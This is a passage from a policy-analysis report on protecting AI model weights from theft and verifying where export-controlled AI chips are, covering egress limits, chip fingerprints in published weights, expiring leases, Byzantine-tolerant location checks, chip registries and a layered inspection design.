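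Suppose each server at one of the hypothetical operator's inference sites handles 32 conversations at once and writes 40 tokens per second in each. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so each server sends out about 5 kilobytes per second, and the site's 125 servers together send about 640 kilobytes per second. If the operator limited the site's outgoing data to that rate, a thief would need 18 days to send out a terabyte, even if they blocked every answer to customers and used the full limit.

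A careful thief would use only a small part of the connection. But if the thief had access to many sites, each could send a different part of the weights. The table shows how long it would take to collect the full terabyte.

| Share of outgoing data that the thief uses | From one site | From all 200 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 days | 2.2 hours |
| 1% | 5 years | 9 days |

The limit is therefore much weaker if the operator applies it to each site separately. To notice a theft spread over 200 sites, the operator would have to compare the data leaving all of them with the answers customers received.

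Real limits would also have to be looser. Two servers that share one copy of the weights can handle 314 conversations, so the same site could legitimately send out almost five times as much text. A limit that allowed this would let a thief take the weights in under four days. Images and video need far more data than text. A site that reads prompts and sends its stored intermediate results to another site may also need a very fast connection. The Moonshot system used 13 gigabits per second for this, enough to carry a terabyte in about ten minutes. An operator who wants tight limits on outgoing data would have to avoid splitting requests between sites, or treat both sites as one secure area.

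Limits on network traffic don't stop someone from carrying weights out on a hard drive, so the operator also has to control what people take out of the building. Training campuses also need a fast way to send new versions of the weights to the inference sites. The operator could route all these transfers through one exit and require two people to approve each one.

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing data from the systems that held its weights. The limits were part of stricter security rules that it adopted when it released Claude Opus 4. The rules were meant mainly to protect against attackers such as criminal groups, and Anthropic did not expect them to stop the most capable states. Outsiders could not check the limits, so a verifier would have had to rely on Anthropic's statement.

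### What each extra site adds

Every new inference site gives thieves more opportunities to steal model weights, because it has its own disks, backups, network connection, administrators and repair staff, and some of those people may work for another company. A site abroad is also subject to another government. Peterson and colleagues point out that authorities in a foreign country may be able to obtain data stored there with a search warrant.

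A second replica in the same building adds less risk than the first, because it shares the same staff, connection and locks. The number of sites is therefore a better guide to the risk of theft than the operator's total of 25,000 replicas. Suppose, for illustration, that each site independently has a 0.1% chance per year of having the weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 0.2% with two campuses and 18% with 202 sites.

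Having fewer sites would help much less if they all ran the same software, because a thief who found a flaw in that software could exploit it at any site.

In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, recommended that developers keep all copies of their weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems. A developer that serves its model from 200 sites is not doing this. Nevo and colleagues also recommended giving fewer people access to the weights, making the weights harder to extract through the software people use to run the models, and using protected hardware to secure them during use.

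The hypothetical operator could serve the same customers from ten sites with 20,000 chips each. Customers would hardly notice the extra network delay, but the operator would need about 29 megawatts at each site instead of 1.5, and it could promise local data processing in fewer countries.

It could instead keep the small sites but not give them the full model. If they ran only the small guessing model from a system like Martin and Dogar's, a thief there would get only that model.

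The operator could also split the large model's layers between two sites, so that a thief would have to break into both, but this would make answers much slower. If each token takes 0.12 seconds to pass from one site to the other, the model can write at most about eight tokens per second in each conversation, compared with 40 in the earlier example.

### Export rules for weights

The American Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025, included a control on the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send these weights to many countries. Published weights were exempt because anyone could already download them.

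In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would withdraw the framework.

The framework had no way to find undeclared copies. If a company had applied for a licence to send its weights to Malaysia, officials would have known about that copy. If the company had sent the weights secretly, officials would have had to rely on a whistleblower, a leaked document or an intelligence service to find out. The framework might still have worked on large American companies, which have many employees who could report a violation and a lot to lose from a prosecution. It would have been much less likely to stop a thief, who was already breaking the law.

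Controls on chips are easier to check than controls on weights, because a regulator can at least ask where an identified chip is and get a useful answer. The November 2026 rule dropped the classification for weights and tightened the controls on chips, which is consistent with this difference, though it may not have been the bureau's reason for the change.

### What published weights reveal about chips

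Weights can contain evidence of the hardware that produced them. Training starts from random numbers whose pattern depends partly on the chip that generates them, and traces of that pattern remain in the finished weights. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 2026), Will DePue recovered these traces from published models and searched about six trillion combinations of starting values and chip layouts for one that reproduced them.

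Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group released from April 2026 onwards matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which companies can't export to China without a licence. Earlier models from the same four developers matched the older Hopper generation. The method was right for all 24 models tested whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The strongest results for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, a measure of how far a result is from chance. The best accidental match in a search of that size should reach about 8 sigma.

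This is good evidence of which type of chip created the starting weights. It also suggests, but does not prove, that the developers used Blackwell chips for the training. But DePue says the analysis does not establish where the chips were, how the developers got access to them or whether anyone broke the export rules. The developers could have used chips in China or rented chips in Malaysia over the internet. DePue estimates that each training run needed about 500 to 3,000 chips for two to three months, so the runs could have taken place at data centres far too small to be listed in Epoch AI's database.

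The traces also don't show where the weights are now, because every exact copy contains the same traces. They might help to identify a stolen model after someone has found it. For example, DePue found that two of Moonshot's models, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1-Pro, started from the same random numbers, which suggests that the second may be a further-trained version of the first. A developer who suspected that a rival had published a modified copy of its model could look for a similar match, but couldn't do so if the rival kept the weights private.

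## What can verification schemes take from distributed systems?

A distributed system is a group of computers that do one job together over a network, such as the machines in several cities that hold a bank's accounts. Its designers must handle machines that stop responding, report wrong values, or join and leave while the others keep working. A verifier checking chips at 202 sites has similar problems and can borrow some of the solutions. The main difference is that a smuggler can choose when a chip seems to fail, whereas computers in a distributed system usually fail by accident.

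### When a chip stops answering

Computers in a distributed system often send each other short messages at regular intervals to show that they are working. If one misses several in a row, the others treat it as failed and take over its work. This can be wrong, because a broken cable also stops messages from a working computer. Waiting longer reduces false alarms but delays the response to real failures.

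A chip that stops replying to its landmark may be broken, switched off, disconnected or in the process of being smuggled. Alpay and Alpay point out that whoever controls the machine can cut its power or refuse to run the check. A smuggled chip's new owner has no reason to run it, so most smuggled chips would stop replying. Catching them therefore depends more on a good rule for missing replies than on precise timing.

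*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that if a slow reply can't rule out a restricted location, regulators could assume the chip is there. Applying the same rule to chips that don't reply at all is an inference, and the rule would need some allowance for ordinary faults. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, the hypothetical operator would replace about 1,800 of its 400,000 chips a year, or five a day. If the verifier accepted every report of a broken chip, the operator could report 3,600 a year and sell the 1,800 that still worked.

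The verifier could instead demand stronger evidence the longer a chip stays silent. The times in this table are only examples.

| Time without a valid reply | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 1 day | Repeats the check and sees whether other chips at the site are silent too |
| 3 days | Asks the operator for an explanation and checks it with someone else, such as the network company |
| 7 days | Tells the operator to send in the chip within 48 hours, working or not |
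| 9 days | Counts the chip as missing and sends an inspector |

Avellar and Grunewald propose an investigation or inspection when an owner fails to return a requested chip. A broken chip can't sign a challenge, so the chipmaker might have to examine it to confirm it isn't a replica.

Wrongly suspecting that a computer has failed usually does little harm, because another computer takes over its work. But the owner of a wrongly suspected chip could lose an export licence, so if a chip only fails to respond, the verifier should request the chip rather than penalise the owner.

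### Permission that expires

Suppose one computer gives another permission to edit a shared file, and the second then stops responding. The first can't get the permission back by asking. A common solution is a lease, which expires at a set time unless the holder renews it. After it expires, the first computer can let another computer edit the file without finding out what happened to the holder.

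A lease on a chip would work in much the same way. If the chip couldn't renew its lease, it would stop working wherever it was, and the verifier wouldn't need to know why it was silent. The closest proposal is offline licensing, which Gabriel Kulp and colleagues put forward for AI chips in 2024. As *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes it, with details from a later design by James Petrie, it would work like this:

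1. A licence provider signs a licence that names one chip and allows it a set amount of work.
2. The chip checks the signature using the provider's public key, which it keeps in memory that nobody can change.
3. The chip rejects licences for other chips and licences older than the last one it used.
4. A meter on the chip counts the work.
5. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it gets a new licence.

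Intel already sells a commercial version of offline licensing, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. Offline licensing doesn't by itself involve location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* mentions deactivating chips that are found in export-controlled countries, and a lease could do this by requiring a location check at every renewal.

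For example, the hypothetical operator's chips might have seven-day leases that they renew every day after passing a timing check. If a smuggler unplugs a chip just after a renewal and needs three days to get it running in Shenzhen, the chip will work there for four more days. An honest site that loses its internet connection has at least six days to fix it before any chips stop. The table compares this with other leases.

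| Length of lease | Renewed | Longest a smuggled chip runs after three days in transit | Outage that every honest chip survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Hourly | 0 days | 23 hours |
| 7 days | Daily | 4 days | 6 days |
| 7 days | Weekly | 4 days | None |
| 30 days | Daily | 27 days | 29 days |

Frequent renewal helps honest sites without helping smugglers, but a longer lease helps both.

These figures assume that the lease counts calendar time, which requires a secure clock that keeps running while the chip is switched off for shipping. Petrie prefers to count clock cycles, the steps a chip performs while it is on, because they are fairly easy to track and harder to tamper with. But a chip uses no cycles during shipping, so it would arrive in Shenzhen with a full seven days of work left.

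Each new licence would also have to replace the old allowance instead of adding to it. Otherwise, a chip that received a seven-day allowance every day would accumulate six unused days' worth each time, and after two months it could run for almost a year without another check.

A smuggler would try to disable the lease, because a chip that stops after a week is of little use for a training run of two or three months. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that enforcement built into chips is among the least mature of 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Petrie's sturdier design would spread about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each able to shut off essential functions, and together they would use less than 1% of an H100's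 transistors. Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A firmware update might bring a simpler version to existing chips within about a year, but that version would be vulnerable to physical attacks.

In an ordinary distributed system, a computer stops when its lease expires because its software follows the rules. A smuggler has physical access to the chip and wants to break those rules. Leases on chips would also create a new risk for honest owners. If the licence server failed for eight days, all 400,000 of the operator's chips would stop, including those serving hospitals. A government that controlled the server could stop another country's chips on purpose. The Chip Security Act does not require such a shut-off.

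A milder kind of lease would leave the chip running but cut off its access to secrets. *Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for servers with unreliable connections. A server that passes a check of its software and location gets a result that stays valid for a set period. After an outage, it has to pass the check again before it can receive valuable secrets such as decryption keys. This might be enough for a developer that releases the key to its weights only to approved machines.

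### When some landmarks are wrong

If a single landmark reports a falsely short time, like the faulty probe that Alpay and Alpay discarded, a distant chip can pass the location check. A similar problem arises in distributed systems when computers must agree on a value but some may send false or contradictory messages.

*BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by ignoring the most restrictive measurements. If up to three of ten landmarks may be compromised, the method discards the three smallest limits in each direction from the claimed location. The chip could then be anywhere inside at least seven of the ten discs.

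For example, a verifier with three landmarks in Kuala Lumpur might assume that at most one is compromised. The verifier discards the shortest response time and judges the chip by the next shortest. A chip in Hainan can't answer the two honest landmarks in less than 12.7 milliseconds, so it fails even if the compromised landmark reports 1 millisecond. A compromised landmark could also report 50 milliseconds to try to make an honest chip fail. If the honest landmarks measure 1 and 2 milliseconds, the verifier discards the 1 and the chip passes with the 2. With only one honest landmark and one compromised one, the verifier would discard the honest time and the chip would fail with the 50.

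The number of landmarks needed depends on what the verifier wants to prevent. If at most f landmarks may be compromised, the minimums are as follows.

| What the verifier wants | Landmarks needed | If f is 1 | If f is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distant chip passes | f + 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Compromised landmarks also can't make an honest chip fail | 2f + 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Both, even when f honest landmarks are unreachable | 3f + 1 | 4 | 10 |

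If f landmarks are compromised, 2f + 1 landmarks, an honest majority, are enough when the verifier can wait for every honest landmark's report. After it discards f short times, at least one honest time remains, however long the false ones are. If f honest landmarks are unreachable, only n − f of the n landmarks report, and f of those reports may be false. The verifier needs at least f + 1 of the remaining n − 2f honest reports, so n must be at least 3f + 1. The 3f + 1 minimum also applies when landmarks have no central verifier and must agree among themselves through unsigned messages, because a compromised landmark could send each of the others a different message.

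Sheng and colleagues set a time limit and count any landmark that misses it as one of those to discard. The total number of missing and compromised landmarks therefore can't exceed the number the method allows for.

If the hypothetical operator has inference sites in 40 metropolitan areas, one landmark in each area would cost $1 million a year in total, three would cost $3 million, and four would cost $4 million. The extra landmarks would add little security if they all ran on the same cloud service, because one break-in at that service could compromise every landmark in a city.

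With 450 landmarks, the method could show that about 45% of honest devices were within 100 km of where they claimed to be, and about 95% within 1,000 km. But Sheng and colleagues assume that compromised landmarks are scattered at random, whereas a smuggler would attack the ones near a particular site. If the verifier has only three landmarks in Kuala Lumpur and two are compromised, a chip in Hainan can pass as being there, even if the other 447 landmarks are all honest. The verifier therefore has to apply the rule separately in each area.

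### VerLoc

Kohls and Diaz (2021), in *VerLoc*, do without trusted landmarks altogether. The computers in a network, called nodes, check each other's locations:

1. Each node publishes its public key and claimed location.
2. The network then generates a random number that determines which nodes test each other, so nobody can choose friendly partners. In the simulations, most nodes have at least 80 partners.
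3. The partners ping each other 200 times in each direction and publish the shortest times.
4. Anyone can use these times to estimate where each node is and which country it is in.
5. A node fails if fewer than 20% of its pairs of measurements fit plausible signal speeds.

The 20% threshold is low because more than half of an honest node's pairs fail the speed test even without an attack.

Kohls and Diaz simulated 1,000 nodes in 15 European countries. The dishonest nodes claimed to be in the wrong country and worked together to fake their times.

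| Dishonest nodes | Honest nodes confirmed in the right country | Honest nodes rejected | False locations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 815 of 950 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 627 of 800 | 23 | 0 |
| 250 | 555 of 750 | 58 | 0 |
| 300 | 476 of 700 | 105 | 3 |
| 350 | 401 of 650 | 151 | 3 |

The remaining honest nodes passed the speed test but appeared to be in another country. Kohls and Diaz conclude that VerLoc can withstand up to about 20% dishonest nodes. Above that, the main problem is that it rejects honest nodes. With 300 dishonest nodes, VerLoc rejected 15% of the honest nodes but accepted only 1% of the dishonest nodes' false claims.

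Nym, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, has run a prototype that located 943 of its European nodes with a median error of 60 km and an average error of 178 km. Kohls and Diaz did not expect anyone to be manipulating the measurements, so the run did not test resistance to cheating. They measured error against the towns that the operators had named, so some of it may come from wrong or imprecise claims.

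The hypothetical operator couldn't rely on VerLoc to have its 200 sites confirm each other's locations, because it controls them all and, if dishonest, could falsify the results from every node. The method would make more sense if rival cloud companies or the parties to an international agreement tested each other's sites. Under such an agreement, though, one country's sites could easily make up more than 20% of the total. Using VerLoc for AI chips is an inference, as Kohls and Diaz had privacy networks and blockchains in mind.

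No method of reaching agreement helps against a copied key, because every honest landmark will then agree on the wrong place.

### Counting chips that move

A bank that adds up its accounts one branch at a time can get the wrong total. If a customer moves $1,000 from Penang to Singapore after the bank has counted Penang but before it counts Singapore, the bank counts the money twice. If the bank counts Singapore first and the customer moves the money before the bank counts Penang, the bank misses the money.

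Distributed systems can avoid this by taking a consistent snapshot. Each branch records its balance and immediately sends the other a marker. Money that arrives after a branch has recorded its balance but before the other branch's marker must have been in transit, so the bank counts it separately.

Visiting sites one after another causes the same error with chips. An inspector who visits 20 of the hypothetical operator's inference sites every three months needs two and a half years to see all 200. If the operator has sold the chips from four sites, it can refill each one with chips from an already inspected site before the inspector arrives. The inspector then counts 200,000 chips, although only 196,000 are left. An honest operator that moves 1,000 chips from an unvisited site to a visited one would appear to have lost them.

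Having each chip sign a challenge would reveal whether the same chip had turned up twice, but not whether a chip seen in Malaysia in January was still there in June.

Landmarks can check all the sites at almost the same time, which is good enough if a round of checks takes less time than moving a chip. If 40 landmarks each cover 5,000 chips and send each chip 20 pings that take 10 milliseconds apiece, the round takes about 17 minutes, which is too short for anyone to unplug a chip in Penang and install it in Singapore.

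Chips in transit can't respond, so the verifier has to count them separately, as the bank does with money in transit. Suppose the operator has registered 200,000 inference chips. In one round, 198,900 respond, 40 are under repair and 1,000 are in a shipment that the operator has declared. That leaves 60 chips unexplained. The shipment also needs a deadline, and any of its chips that haven't responded from the new site by then count as missing.

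Avellar and Grunewald's random return requests could work as a physical snapshot of a sample of chips. If the verifier asks for 150 chips from all 200 sites on the same day, with 48 hours to send them, the operator has little time to move chips between sites. Using the requests as a snapshot of all the sites is this report's inference.

The bank's method relies on each branch recording its balance honestly, but a chip operator with copied keys could fake replies from chips it no longer has.

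### Keeping the list up to date

Computers in a distributed system keep a list of the group's current members and make a new numbered version whenever a machine joins or leaves. Without this list, they can't distinguish a machine that has failed from one that somebody deliberately removed.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that the Bureau of Industry and Security run a chip registry. Ideally, it would include chips that companies re-export from one foreign country to another, though tracking those would require foreign cooperation. The bureau's current export records mostly show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many it still has. A precedent for better records is the bureau's Validated End User programme, which requires data centres approved in advance to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

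The difficult part is recording changes without giving smugglers an easy excuse. The following rules are an inference from the way computers manage membership.

| Event | Evidence that the registry requires |
|---|---|
| Manufacture | The chipmaker enters the chip's public key |
| Sale or transfer | Seller and buyer both sign, and the seller stays responsible until the chip answers from its new site |
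| Repair | The chipmaker receives the broken chip and cancels its key |
| Retirement | An auditor watches the operator destroy the chip |

Retirement may be a bigger loophole than repairs. If chips last five years on average, the hypothetical operator retires 80,000 a year, about 44 times as many as it replaces because of faults. Many retired chips would still work, and an operator that only had to declare them retired could sell them to anyone.

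The registry also needs protection against changes to old entries. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the history so far. If someone alters an old entry, the hash in the next entry no longer matches. Krishnan and colleagues suggest such a log for location checks. Each new challenge depends on the log's latest hash, so a server can't prepare its answer in advance, and a skipped check leaves a visible gap.

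Whoever runs the log could still keep two versions and show each to different people. VerLoc's prototype has a similar weakness because each node publishes its measurements on its own server. The registry could prevent conflicting versions by regularly sending the log's latest hash to chipmakers, auditors and other governments, who could compare what they received.

Inspectors can use a log to prove that an entry hasn't changed since it was written, but not that it was true. If a reseller and a smuggler both sign a false record of a transfer, the log will only show that the record hasn't been altered.

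### Tying a program to a place

These methods can also apply to programs. Large companies often give each program a digital credential that it shows to other programs before they exchange data. Krishnan and colleagues, who work at companies including JPMorgan Chase, Intel and Oracle, propose issuing these credentials only to programs on approved servers in approved places. They published the proposal as a draft with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. The June 2026 version is an individual submission, not an adopted standard, and expires on 15 December 2026.

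In the proposal, a security module on the server signs a single statement covering the server's boot state, the program that manages credentials, the server's location and a fresh random number. A verifier checks the statement before the server gets a credential. Because one signature covers everything, nobody can attach an old location to a new check of the software. The server can also prove that it is inside an approved area without revealing its coordinates.

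Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the module will sign false location data if someone deceives the sensor. They recommend combining independent sources, such as authenticated satellite signals and a mobile network's own records, and leave timing-based methods to future work. Their published working code can take the location from a configuration file if it has no satellite or mobile data, in which case the module only signs what an administrator typed. The module also identifies the server, not its GPUs.

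A related draft, *TWI WIMSE-CREDS Profile* (2026), covers credentials for replicas running in protected hardware. It lists hardware location among the attributes that replicas of the same program share. With these credentials, an operator could give its replicas in Malaysia and Virginia different identities, and a customer's software could then refuse to send data to the wrong group.

### A layered design for the hypothetical operator

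A verifier checking the hypothetical operator could combine these ideas with the cheaper checks from earlier proposals. It would put three landmarks in each of the 40 metropolitan areas and three at each training campus, 126 in all. At $25,000 a year each, they would cost about $3.2 million annually, or $8 per chip. The landmarks would challenge every chip once a day, all within the same unannounced hour.

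| Layer | What it detects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and tamper-evident log | Altered records, conflicting claims to a chip, retired chips that reappear | Proposed |
| Daily timed challenges | Chips that answer too slowly from their declared area | Prototype on H100s; the rule for discarding false times built for ordinary computers |
| Comparing all the day's replies with the registry | Chips that are missing without an explanation | Inference |
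| Deadlines for silent chips | Removed chips that the operator reports as broken or offline | Inference |
| 150 random return requests every three months | Missing chips whose keys someone has copied | Proposed |
| On-site inspections | Tampering, replicas, problems at offline sites, unregistered chips in the building | In use |
| Location-bound program credentials | Approved programs running outside their permitted area | Draft standard with working code |

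A verification scheme could add a lease if a law or treaty allowed it. The lease would limit how long a missing chip stayed useful, but it would not detect missing chips.

Suppose the operator secretly removes 500 of the 1,000 chips at its Malaysian site. If it hasn't copied their keys, 500 replies are missing the next day. The other 500 chips still reply, so a broken cable to the site can't be the cause. The verifier could skip the usual waiting period and ask for ten of the silent chips within 48 hours. An inspector could be at the site within a week.

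If the operator has copied the keys, the daily checks don't detect the missing chips. These are only 0.25% of the inference chips, so one round of 150 return requests has a 31% chance of including at least one of them. After four rounds, the chance is 78%. If a tip-off leads the verifier to ask for ten chips from the Malaysian site alone, the chance is 99.9%, because half the chips there are missing.

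Inspectors can also look for signs that someone has opened a chip to extract its key. CNAS (2024) suggests that chips that show lasting evidence of tampering could be secure enough where occasional inspections are possible. Ansari similarly argues that governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than hardware that nobody can break into.

Almost all of these layers would miss chips that never entered the registry, because landmark challenges and return requests apply only to registered chips. An inspector might come across some at a declared site. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory, which would register them before anyone could hide them.
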